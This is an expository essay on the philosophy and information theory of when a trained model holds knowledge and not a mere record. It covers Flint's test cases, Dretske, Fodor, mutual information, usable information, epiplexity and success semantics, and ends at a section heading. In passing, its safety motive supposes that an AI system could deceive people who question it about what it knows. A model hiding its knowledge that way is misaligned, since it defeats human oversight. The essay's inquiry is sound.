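# When a Trained Structure Counts as Knowledge Rather Than a Mere Record

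## The question: what a model has that a recording lacks

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about which states inside a brain or a machine represent things outside it. The disagreement matters most for systems that store a lot of information but may not know anything. A security camera stores hours of video, but nobody says it knows anything about the people it films. A person who watched the same video would learn something about them. Neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, are harder to classify because they can store some of their training data word for word and also answer questions that appear nowhere in it.

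In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (2021), Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, considers a robot vacuum that has been saving its sensor data to an internal drive. Flint would be mildly concerned to discover this, but much more concerned to discover that the vacuum had been using the data to derive a sophisticated model of human psychology. Most owners would probably agree. Yet the vacuum computed the model from what was already on the drive, so the model has no more mutual information with the household than the recordings did, and may well have less. Mutual information is the standard measure of, roughly, how many bits one thing gives you about another. The owner's added concern is therefore about something other than the quantity of information.

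Flint (2021), in the six-post series *The accumulation of knowledge*, tried to define what a model has that a recording lacks. Suppose someone points to one region of a closed physical system, such as a shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. How would you test the claim? Flint poses the same problem for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. There you don't know in advance how the supposed knowledge is encoded, or where the supposed knower ends and its surroundings begin.

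The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), lists what a good answer would need. The answer should give necessary and sufficient conditions for accumulating knowledge, and anything that steers the future towards goals should meet them. It should also work at the level of physics, without taking "agent" or "computer" as basic notions, though it may define them in simpler terms. It doesn't have to provide a practical way to detect knowledge.

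These strict demands come from a safety worry. Developers produce AI systems by automated search, with limited understanding of how the results work inside, so a system might know more about its surroundings or its own training than anyone intended. Questioning the system won't settle the matter if it may be deceiving people, so Flint wanted a criterion that applies directly to its internals. He tried four definitions, the last of which tied knowledge to effective action, but he found counterexamples to all of them and ended the series without proposing another.

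The challenge may have no answer. Chris Leong, commenting on the opening post, suggested that a collection of particles contains knowledge only relative to some way of interpreting it. Flint replied by asking whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe, designed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

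### Five test cases

Any account of knowledge has to deal with the following five cases, most of which come from Flint's posts and the comments on them.

- A rock orbits the Earth. Light bouncing off the planet leaves subatomic traces on its surface, so in principle the rock carries a great deal of information about human affairs, in a form nobody could practically extract.
- A data recorder stores everything its sensors pick up and does nothing with it. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint fits one to a go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its course and carries on.
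- A ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone uses the chart.
- A map is wrong. It shows a clear channel where there is a sandbank, and a crew that trusts it runs aground.
- An accurate text forms by chance. Somebody puts a dot on a map at random and it happens to mark the position of a lost object, or erosion cuts a true sentence into a stone.

Intuitions about these cases differ. Hardly anyone would say that the rock knows about human affairs, although one commenter did. Flint accepts that the recorder accumulates some knowledge, and objects only to the idea that replacing its data with a model is always a loss. He also finds it strange to deny that the chart is knowledge just because nobody went on to use it. In a comment on that post, Charlie Steiner plausibly suggested that we count maps as knowledge before seeing anyone read them because we expect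 nearby agents to be able to read them. If he is right, what makes the chart special depends partly on the agents around it.

People also disagree about the random dot. Chloe Thompson, who raised it in a comment on Flint's opening post, proposed a measure that would count the dot as knowledge. She thought this an advantage because one could then assess an inscription without knowing its history. Most philosophers who work on knowledge would not count it, for reasons discussed below. The wrong map raises a separate difficulty, because an account has to allow for a state that is about the coast but mistaken about it, and this is surprisingly hard to do using only the correlation between the map and the coast.

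### Record, representation, content, belief and knowledge

Writers on this subject use the same few words in different senses, so it helps to fix them.

A record is a structure from which someone could recover facts about its causes, whether or not anything in the system ever does. The rock, the recorder's drive and the chart are all records. *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing* (Wilson 2022), a paper on the philosophy of photography, gives the example of a tideline, which records the waves on a shore without representing them. Some philosophers use "recording" more narrowly. John Kulvicki, whose account Wilson draws on, holds that a recording must allow playback, which reproduces the pattern it captured. He also calls the process "witless", meaning that it works without anyone attending to what it captures. The vacuum's stored video fits this narrower definition, but the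 rock almost certainly doesn't.

A representation is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. The paper chart qualifies if the system is taken to be the ship and its crew. A representation's content is what would have to be true for it to be right. A record differs from a representation even when it records one. Martin Roth, in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, summarises the philosopher John Haugeland's example of a photograph of a written description. A reader can recover the description's content from a clear photograph, but the photograph doesn't share that content, because it shows light and dark on a page, while the description might be about a crime scene. Similarly, a language model might store a great many sentences without having any internal state about the things they describe.

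The requirement that a representation can be wrong excludes many states that merely carry information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a looser usage common in machine learning, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. On this usage, your heart rate represents how excited you are. The review illustrates what this usage misses with the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person reaches left for an object on the right, and the natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But their visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone gives no basis for calling those states wrong.

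Baker and colleagues separate four properties that an internal state may have. The state may carry information, that information may be useful for the system's goals, the information may be in a format the rest of the system can process, and the system may use it. A state can have some of these properties without the others, and much of the debate about what counts as a representation is about which ones to require.

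A belief is a representation that the system treats as true when producing its behaviour. A crew that steers by a chart believes what it shows, but the crew could keep the same chart on board without believing it if they knew it was forged.

Knowledge, at minimum, is a state that is about the world and correct by more than luck. A wrong map can't be knowledge, though it may still be a representation. Accuracy can't explain the difference between a model and a recording, because a model with mistakes still has something that a flawless recording lacks.

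### Why philosophers ask for more

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) gives the textbook formula: a person knows that P if and only if P is true, they believe that P, and they are justified in believing it. Belief here means outright belief, something like having settled the question, which is stronger than thinking P likely.

The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he didn't know it would. However, a justified belief can also be true by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770 CE, described people looking for water who see a mirage, walk to the spot and happen to find water there under a rock. Their belief was true and they had a reason for it, but they seem only to have been lucky. Philosophers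 have since proposed many repairs to the formula, and none has won wide acceptance.

Some philosophers also recognise a lightweight sense of "knowledge" that needs only true belief. If you ask how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, you may just want the number who would give the right answer, however they came by it.

Research on language models often uses the word even more loosely. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice of saying that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". The same model may answer Berlin to that wording and Hamburg to another. Fierro and colleagues also asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The model doesn't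 know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a belief to fit with everything else the system believes. It does know this under a pragmatic definition, which requires only that the belief lead to correct predictions about relevant matters most of the time. A handful of questions is very weak evidence about that model, but the example shows how much the answer can depend on the definition.

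The same paper reports a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not in practice know things and 11% said that they do. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Part of this gap is probably a disagreement about what "know" means, since 52% of the computer scientists agreed with a definition of knowledge as true belief and 49% of the philosophers disagreed with it.

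One good reason for the thin usage is that the stricter analyses define knowledge as belief that meets further conditions, and it is an open question whether a robot vacuum or a neural network has beliefs. In one of his replies, Flint says he uses "knowledge" for whatever is both informative and ready for action, and admits that this may stretch the term. Much of the debate about knowledge in machines is really about representation, and sometimes about belief. Some condition about luck is still needed, because without it the sentence that erosion cut into a stone would count as knowledge as much as the ship's chart does.

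### What a neural network contains

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. It computes *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming list, *W* and *b* are the weights, and *h* is the list of activations passed to the next layer. The network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time.

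Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. A program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a single number that measures how bad the outputs were. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times, and nobody decides what a particular weight should stand for.

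Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is close to 0 when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. To generate text, a program picks a token from the network's output, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

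*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues from the training procedure that if large language models have beliefs at all, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens. This inference is questionable because the loss determines which outputs training favours, but not what internal structure produces them.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on feedback. People, other models or automatic checks score its answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can change what the model asserts while leaving much of the structure built in pretraining in place, so its assertions may not reflect that structure.

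Researchers look inside a network in two main ways. One is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a passage describes the past or the future. If the probe works on new passages, the activations are at least a record of that property, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use the second method, an intervention, in which they deliberately change activations or weights and see how the output changes. If they push the activations from the pattern for "past" towards the pattern for "future" and the network's verbs change tense to match, that is evidence that the network was using the pattern, provided the push didn't disturb much else.

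People use the word "knowledge" for two things in a model. One is a lasting structure in the weights. Whatever lets a model name the capital of Germany in any conversation is still there when nobody is running the model, much as a sleeping person still knows the answer. The other is a temporary state in the activations. While a model processes a story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer, some pattern of activations may represent that the keys are in the drawer. A different story produces different activations, but the weights stay the same.

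Flint saw no need for a similar distinction in biology between the knowledge that natural selection builds into a genome over many lifetimes and the knowledge an animal gains in one, because both show up as a capacity for effective action. For networks, the distinction is worth keeping because the evidence differs. A probe on the activations gives direct evidence about the passing state but only indirect evidence about the weights. The test cases can also arise in either place. For example, weights may hold a passage of training text word for word, like the data recorder, and activations may carry a fact that no later layer uses, much like the chart on the sunken ship. Saying that a model has forgotten a fact is usually a claim about its weights, while saying that it lied is a claim about its state when it answered.

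## Knowledge as information: covariation and what a limited reader can extract

A model and a recording both have a dependable link to the facts. Such links are common. The mercury in a thermometer, for example, rises and falls with the temperature of the room, so anyone who looks at it can learn the temperature. Philosophers call this kind of link covariation, and knowledge may seem to be just covariation of the right sort. That view would suit Flint's purposes, because whether two things covary is a matter of physics and doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

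### Dretske's theory

The philosopher Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) summarises a theory of this kind that he had published as a book two years earlier. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and would have been lower without it. A petrol gauge carries the information that the tank isn't empty only if its reading guarantees that some petrol is left. The probabilities depend on what the receiver already knows. For example, someone who knows that a chess opponent's knight moved to one of two squares learns where it is when they learn that it didn't move to one of them.

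Covariation carries information only if some law or mechanism connects the two things that vary together. If one phone merely happens to ring every time a stranger across town makes a call, the ringing carries no information about the stranger, however long the coincidence lasts. For the same reason, a dot that somebody puts on a map at random carries no information about the lost object.

Dretske defends his demanding standard, a probability of 1, by showing what goes wrong with anything lower. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know from this that the ball is red, so it would be odd to say that you have the information that it is. A lower threshold would also mean that a copy of a copy could lose information that neither copying step lost. If the threshold were 0.9, two steps could each meet it with a probability of 0.91, but the probability across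 both would be about 0.83.

Requiring certainty is difficult because hardly anything is certain. The spring in a voltmeter, for example, might have weakened since the last check. Dretske therefore treats some conditions, such as a working spring, as fixed background and counts only the possibilities that remain. He admits that what belongs in the background is partly a practical choice.

On Dretske's theory, knowledge is belief caused by information. Suppose your friend's agreed signal is three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. If hearing that pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, you know it. You wouldn't know it if any knock would have convinced you and somebody else might have been at the door. Dharmottara's travellers follow a mirage and find water under a rock. The theory correctly implies that they didn't know water was there, because their belief came from the mirage,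 which doesn't carry that information. The theory doesn't mention justification, which makes it useful for thinking about animals or machines. Dretske wanted to allow that a frog or a dog could know things, even though neither can give reasons.

The orbiting rock doesn't refute Dretske's theory. He accepts that information exists whether or not anyone can extract it, so he could agree that the rock carries plenty. But the rock has no beliefs, and his account of belief bears directly on the difference between a model and a recording. If you glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in it, your visual experience contains the information that there are 28, but you don't believe that there are 28, because you didn't count. To form that belief, you would have to extract the number from the experience and leave the rest behind. Dretske calls this step digitalization. A picture of an apple also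 shows its colour, its size and the bowl it sits in, all of which the statement "that is an apple" leaves out. He thinks a system recognises something only once it has discarded information in this way, so a computer that could only pass on what it received would recognise nothing.

So the data recorder falls short because it keeps everything, and the robot vacuum might gain something by replacing its recordings with a smaller model. I think this is the theory's most useful idea here, although it can't be the whole answer.

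A smoke alarm also discards nearly all the information about the air in a kitchen except whether it contains smoke, yet few people would say the alarm has beliefs about smoke. For Dretske, it lacks beliefs because it has no history of learning. He also needs learning to explain mistakes.

### How a covarying state could be wrong

Dretske defines information so that it cannot be false. If a tank is empty, no gauge can carry the information that it isn't. Beliefs can be false, so a belief's content can't just be the information it carries at the time. Dretske instead bases that content on the information that the type of state came to carry during learning. A child learns what birds are from examples and corrections, until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure is active, and it represents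 the aeroplane as a bird because responding to birds is the function it acquired during learning.

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, pressed an objection to accounts like this in the 1980s. The child's state occurs when she sees birds and also when she sees certain aeroplanes. We want to say that it means *bird* and that she is wrong about the aeroplanes. But the state covaries even better with the wider class that includes both birds and those aeroplanes. If covariation fixes content, the state means *bird or such an aeroplane*, and she made no mistake. The same reasoning would turn any mistake into a correct use of an odder concept. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

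Pointing to the learning period doesn't obviously help, because if an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, the child would have called it a bird then too. Her state was already disposed to respond to both. Unlike childhood, a neural network's training on labelled photographs has a clear end, but a finite set of photographs always fits many possible contents. If no photograph showed an aeroplane, a state for birds and a state for birds-or-aeroplanes would have covaried with the training examples equally well. One could reply that training would have corrected the network if an aeroplane had come up, but this appeals to what training favours as well as to what the state covaried with, and so moves towards theories that fix content by selection history.

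Fodor's own proposal uses only causal links but ranks them by which depends on which. Aeroplanes set off the child's state only because birds do. If birds stopped setting it off, aeroplanes would stop too, but if she learned to tell aeroplanes from birds, birds would still set it off. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and on his proposal it is why the state means *bird*.

Critics often call the proposal circular, because it's unclear why the dependence should run in that direction unless the state already means *bird*. Another objection is that birds and aeroplanes both set off the state through a winged outline against the sky. The state's link to the outline looks more basic than its link to either birds or aeroplanes, which suggests that it means *winged outline*. Fodor could answer that people recognise birds from an open-ended variety of cues, so no single outline is essential.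 But *winged outline* might be the correct reading for a network that relies on one cue. You could try to test this by training the network further until aeroplanes no longer set off the state, checking whether birds still do, and then attempting the reverse. The result would depend on how the extra training changed the weights, so I wouldn't expect it to settle the question on its own.

### Mutual information and the eight boxes

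Dretske's definition of information requires certainty, which neural networks rarely provide. Mutual information is more practical because it comes in degrees. Suppose someone hides an object in one of eight equally likely boxes. Finding it takes three yes-or-no questions, because a good question halves the number of boxes left. The entropy of the object's position is therefore *H*(*X*) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. More generally, entropy is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over the possible outcomes, where *p* is each outcome's probability.

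The mutual information between the position *X* and some record *Y* is the entropy that the record removes:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

Here *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average entropy that remains after seeing *Y*. If a camera always records the right box number, nothing remains, and the mutual information is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If it records only whether the object is in the first four boxes, 2 bits remain and the record provides 1. If it records the right number 90% of the time and otherwise one of the other seven at random, about 0.75 bits remain and the record provides about 2.25. On Dretske's definition, this last camera never carries the information that the object is in box 5, since a reading of 5 leaves a one-in-ten chance that the object is elsewhere.

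The measure has several problems as a definition of knowledge. First, it ignores mistakes. Suppose a fault makes the camera write the number of the next box, or 1 when the object is in box 8. The camera is then always wrong, but its mutual information with the object's position is still 3 bits, because anyone who knew about the fault could correct for it. The measure is also symmetric. The object's position provides as much information about the camera's memory as the memory provides about the position, but nobody thinks the object represents the camera. Finally, the number of bits doesn't specify what the record is about. Dretske makes this complaint about communication theory in general. He points out that you can average the amounts of information in two messages but not their contents, such as the news that your grandmother had a stroke and the news that your daughter is getting married.

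The rock and the data recorder easily pass the test. The rock is even a perfect record of itself, since anything's mutual information with itself equals its entropy.

Flint tried to exclude the rock by requiring what he calls a digital abstraction layer, a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. A computer's memory has such a layer. The electrons in each memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but only the cell's "high" or "low" state matters for predicting what the computer does next. *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* explains that counting only information at this level excludes the marks that stray light makes on a rock. The data recorder still meets the requirement because it stores its recordings in digital memory.

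### Defending the thin notion

Several people thought that Flint had given up on mutual information too soon. One commenter questioned whether the rock has much of it. The light from the Earth mixes with many other influences on the rock's surface, and the mixture might work like a one-time pad, which encrypts a message by using random bits to decide which of its bits to flip (an operation known as XOR). Without the random bits, the result provides no information about the message. Noise can therefore remove mutual information entirely, but ordinary noise seldom does, because it rarely scrambles a signal that evenly. A trace that only slightly favours the right box still provides a fraction of a bit, and an enormous number of such traces with independent noise would together identify the box.

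A better defence makes knowledge depend on the level of description. The commenter duck_master, replying to Flint, was willing to say that the rock knows about human affairs when described atom by atom, but not when described as an ordinary lump of stone. Shifting a few atoms would destroy the rock's traces but leave a paper chart as readable as before. This separates the rock from the chart but not the recorder from a model, since the recorder and the model both survive small disturbances. The commenter also accepted that, on this view, a thing can lack knowledge of a particular fact but nothing lacks knowledge entirely.

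Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, suggested that this thinness might be a strength. He proposed starting with a very basic definition, such as "knowledge is just mutual information", and building up to more complicated kinds. The next level might be know-how, which he would define so broadly that a screw knows how to fit a threaded hole. One could then call information accessible if it makes something better at reaching a goal. Flint liked the approach but replied that it would require a definition of a goal. Demski's first level is a good definition of a record, but the question about the recorder and the model comes up again at the next level, which is still mostly undeveloped.

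### Why processing adds no information

The recorder always scores at least as well as a model computed from its data, and the reason is a theorem. According to the data processing inequality, no calculation on *X* can increase its mutual information with *Y*:

*I*(*t*(*X*);*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

This holds for any function *t*, because whatever you could work out from *t*(*X*) you could also work out from *X* by computing *t* first.

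Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, a neural language model from Google that computes a list of activations for each word in a sentence. Researchers had been asking how much such activations reveal about grammar, for instance whether "love" is a noun or a verb in "love is blind". The activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They can't contain less either, provided that no two sentences produce the same activations, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that the two amounts are equal.

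The assumption is mild, though it ignores the limited precision with which computers store numbers. The proof doesn't require BERT to have learned anything. It would also hold for a network of the same shape with random weights, as long as that network gave every sentence its own activations. Mutual information therefore can't be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for grammar in the activations makes no sense if the aim is to measure information, and they urged researchers to define how easy a fact is to extract.

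Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, drew the opposite lesson, that mutual information was the wrong thing to measure. They point out that if every possible sentence were given its own whole number, that number would have just as much mutual information with the grammar as BERT's activations do, but nobody would want to work out the grammar from it. BERT's calculation has done useful work on the sentence, and a measure of knowledge should take that into account.

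Measuring the length of descriptions doesn't fix this by itself. Chloe Thompson's proposal, which counted the random dot as knowledge, was to measure how much shorter a computer program that describes a fact could be if it had the record as an input. She soon noticed that this doesn't capture how hard the information is to use, because a short program may take a very long time to run. A few lines of code could try every possible key to an encrypted diary, so by this measure the diary would be nearly as informative as the plain text, although the program might take billions of years to finish.

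### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that includes the reader's limits. Choose a family *V* of prediction rules, which are the only rules the reader may use. Each rule takes in *X* and gives a probability to every possible value of *Y*. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family can reach:

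*H*_V(*Y*|*X*) = inf over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)

Here *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that rule *f* gives to the true value after seeing *X*, and "inf" means the lowest value that the rules can reach or come arbitrarily close to. This is the same loss that developers use to train language models, apart from the choice of logarithm. *H*_V(*Y*) is the corresponding figure for a reader who doesn't see *X*. The usable information is the difference:

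*I*_V(*X*→*Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*)

If *V* contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Smaller families give smaller readers, and processing can then create usable information.

For example, let *a* and *b* be two independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let *Y* = *a* XOR *b*. The record *X* is the pair (*a*, *b*). *Y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing *X* determines *Y*, which reduces that entropy to 0, so the mutual information between *X* and *Y* is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

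A reader limited to linear rules computes a weighted sum *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and turns it into a probability that rises steadily with the sum. Learning *a* alone doesn't help, because *Y* is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same goes for *b*. The four possible pairs are the corners of a square, and the two with *Y* = 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The loss is lowest only when both weights are zero and the reader answers "fifty-fifty" every time. This gives a loss of 1 bit, the same as without seeing the pair, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

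Finally, if an earlier process computes *a* XOR *b* and writes the result next to the pair, a linear reader can put a large weight on the new number and get arbitrarily close to certainty. Its loss approaches 0, so the usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information hasn't changed, because *a* and *b* already determined the result.

| Record | Mutual information with *Y* | Usable by a linear reader |
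|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| *a*, *b* and *a* XOR *b* | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Xu and colleagues give the more familiar example of intercepted messages in code. Anyone with unlimited time could in principle work out an enemy's plans from the messages, but for a reader with ordinary abilities they contain almost no usable information until somebody decrypts them. Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. It is easy to predict the product of two large prime numbers from the primes but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to predict the primes from their product.

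This measure handles several of the test cases well. No practical reader can extract any information about human affairs from the rock. The vacuum's model of psychology can contain far more usable information than the recordings behind it, if the reader is a simple control program. The chart keeps its usable information when the ship sinks, because the measure depends on what a reader could do with the chart, whether or not one ever looks. A random dot has no usable information, because over many repetitions its position is independent of the object's.

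Usable information still doesn't explain what makes the wrong map wrong. The camera that always writes the next box number has 3 bits of usable information for any reader able to learn the shift. The measure is defined by the best rule in the family, so it always describes a reader who has already adjusted to the record's faults. The crew that ran aground hadn't adjusted, and we can call their map wrong only if we hold fixed how they actually read it, which requires a particular reader with particular habits.

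### Epiplexity: how much structure there is to learn

Usable information is measured for one question at a time, such as whether a word is a noun. Flint's worry about the vacuum was broader, since a model of psychology helps answer many questions that nobody listed in advance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which measures how much structure a reader with limited computing time can learn from data, whatever the task.

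Imagine sending a dataset to a friend in two parts. First you send a program that predicts data of this kind. Then you send whatever is needed to correct the program's predictions for this particular dataset. A longer program may predict better and shorten the second part, but its own length counts too. Among the programs that run within a time limit *T*, choose the one with the smallest expected total:

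|*P*| + average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)

The first term is the length of the program in bits, which for the winning program is the epiplexity. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the content that still looks random to a reader with that much time. A million fair coin flips have very low epiplexity and about a million bits of entropy, because a tiny program can predict "fifty-fifty" for each flip and a longer one does no better. An endless repetition of 0101 is low in both. A large collection of English text is high in both, because a program that predicts it well must contain a lot about spelling, grammar and the things people write about.

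The time limit matters because some simple processes produce data that look random to a reader without enough time to work out how they were made. A pseudorandom number generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits. For a reader with unlimited time, the string has no more entropy than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any reader with a reasonable time limit, nearly the whole string is random and hardly any of it is structure.

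Experiments with cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life, illustrate the split. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The three rules tested take about the same number of bits to write down. Under rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, the models learned the task almost at once, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so nearly everything counted as random. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and epiplexity was high. A recorder would need the same space to store each rule's output, but only rule 54's output contained much that the models could learn.

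Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The simpler of their two methods, prequential coding, takes the network's loss on each example just before training on it, subtracts the finished network's loss on the same example, and adds up the differences. For example, if the losses on five successive examples were 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits, and the finished network's loss were 4 bits on each, the estimate would be 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 bits. On a graph of the loss, this is the area between the falling curve and its final level. Random data give a flat curve and very easy data give a curve that drops at once, so both estimates are small.

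This is a heuristic, because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't guarantee a bound on the result. The second method, requential coding, avoids that problem by training a "student" network on text that a "teacher" network generates, and counting the bits needed to specify that text to someone who already has the student. It typically takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. The prequential figures tend to be several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and could be used directly to train networks to seek out structure.

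The first results fit the intuition about recordings. In a comparison of web text, chess games and small photographs, the photographs had the most information in total but the least epiplexity. More than 99% of their information was random detail, such as exact pixel values. Even in text, structure was only a tiny part of the information. Household video is presumably similar. If so, a model could be far smaller than the recordings and lose very little of what there was to learn.

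Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the board first. Working out the moves from the board is harder than working out the board from the moves, and the board-first format had higher epiplexity. Networks trained on it did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Both formats contain the same games, so mutual information can't explain the difference.

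Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a network takes in, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task. More epiplexity also doesn't always mean better understanding. In a further experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose with computing power up to a threshold and then fell sharply. This is probably because networks below the threshold had to learn many rules of thumb about recurring patterns, while those above it could run the true rule step by step. The networks that had probably found the real explanation needed the shorter program. Finzi and colleagues think this is uncommon and don't expect it with natural data at realistic levels of computing power, but it shows that epiplexity can't be a straightforward measure of how much a system knows.

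Some of what epiplexity counts may also look more like a record than a model, because epiplexity separates what is worth storing from what isn't. Suppose that a list of arbitrary phone numbers appears thousands of times in a dataset. Storing the list once in the program saves many bits each time the list recurs, so the whole list counts towards epiplexity, although it has no pattern to understand.

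### Whose limits?

Both measures depend on the choice of reader, which can change the result completely. In the XOR example, the same two bits contain no usable information for a linear reader but one full bit for a reader with one extra layer of computation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the broader point that activations can hold a lot of information about something in a form that linear readers can hardly use. The later layers of a network aren't linear, so a test with a linear reader may miss information that the network itself could extract. A reader can also be too powerful. With enough computing power and training, it can do all the extraction itself, and the measure approaches mutual information.

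Other researchers had argued for simple readers, complex ones, a range of both, and readers built from the network's own weights. Hewitt and colleagues decline to name a correct family. They suggest treating the choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property in question. This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it shows only what a certain kind of reader would find in the network, not what the network knows.

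If human abilities set the limits on what a reader can extract, what a system knows could change without any change in the system. If somebody found a fast way to break a cipher, every old message in that cipher would contain more usable information, and a vacuum with encrypted recordings would count as knowing more about its owners. The reader's background knowledge also matters, as it did for Dretske. A person with the key to a code can extract much more from a message than a person without it.

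Dependence on a reader doesn't make the matter arbitrary. Flint's alien artifact differs objectively from an ordinary rock, because a huge range of readers could extract facts from the artifact and perhaps none could extract them from the rock. That difference depends on the two objects and on what computation can do. But counting possible readers gives no sharp line, and it makes the recorder's video highly informative, since any animal with eyes could learn from it.

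When we ask what the vacuum itself knows, the natural reader is the rest of the vacuum. If its control program can't extract anything from the video, the video contains no usable information for the vacuum, even if a burglar could learn a lot from it. A model of psychology in a format the program can process would contain usable information for it. But a part of the vacuum that could read the model might have no influence on where the vacuum goes. To decide whether that part should count as the reader, we have to ask what the information enables the vacuum to do.

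## Knowledge as usefulness: structure that makes action succeed

In his half of *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore 1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore, the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that won't eat a certain sort of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that the behaviour itself could be called a belief that they are poisonous. The belief is true if the behaviour is in fact useful.

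On this view, the robot vacuum's model of psychology would differ from stored video because the model would make the vacuum's actions succeed. This view is more promising than counting bits, but it requires an account of success.

### Success semantics

Ramsey applied the idea only to simple beliefs like the chicken's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, he treated the beliefs of animals without language as dispositions to act, but thought that the beliefs people express also involve words. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs, in a theory called success semantics. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's principle, which is roughly that a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the actions it causes satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose you want biscuits, and a brain state combines with that desire to send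 you to the cupboard. You will get biscuits if they are in the cupboard, so the state is a belief that they are there.

Unlike mutual information, this account allows for mistakes. The condition that would make an action succeed may not hold, and then the belief is false. The faulty camera always writes down the number of the box after the one that holds the object. A robot that opens the box with that number will succeed only if the object is there. It isn't, so the robot has a false belief. If another robot subtracts one before opening a box, the same number gives it a true belief. The crew that ran aground also had a false belief, because they steered in a way that would have worked only if the map's channel had been real.

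Actions usually depend on several beliefs, so the success of one action doesn't show what any single belief contributes. You won't get the biscuits if you are right about the cupboard but wrong about where the kitchen is. The standard reply is to compare many actions, as if solving simultaneous equations. Your belief about the biscuits helps lead you to open the cupboard, tell a guest where to look and leave biscuits off the shopping list. Each action also depends on other beliefs, but this belief adds the same condition for success to all of them, that the biscuits are in the cupboard.

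### Locked cupboards and lucky trains

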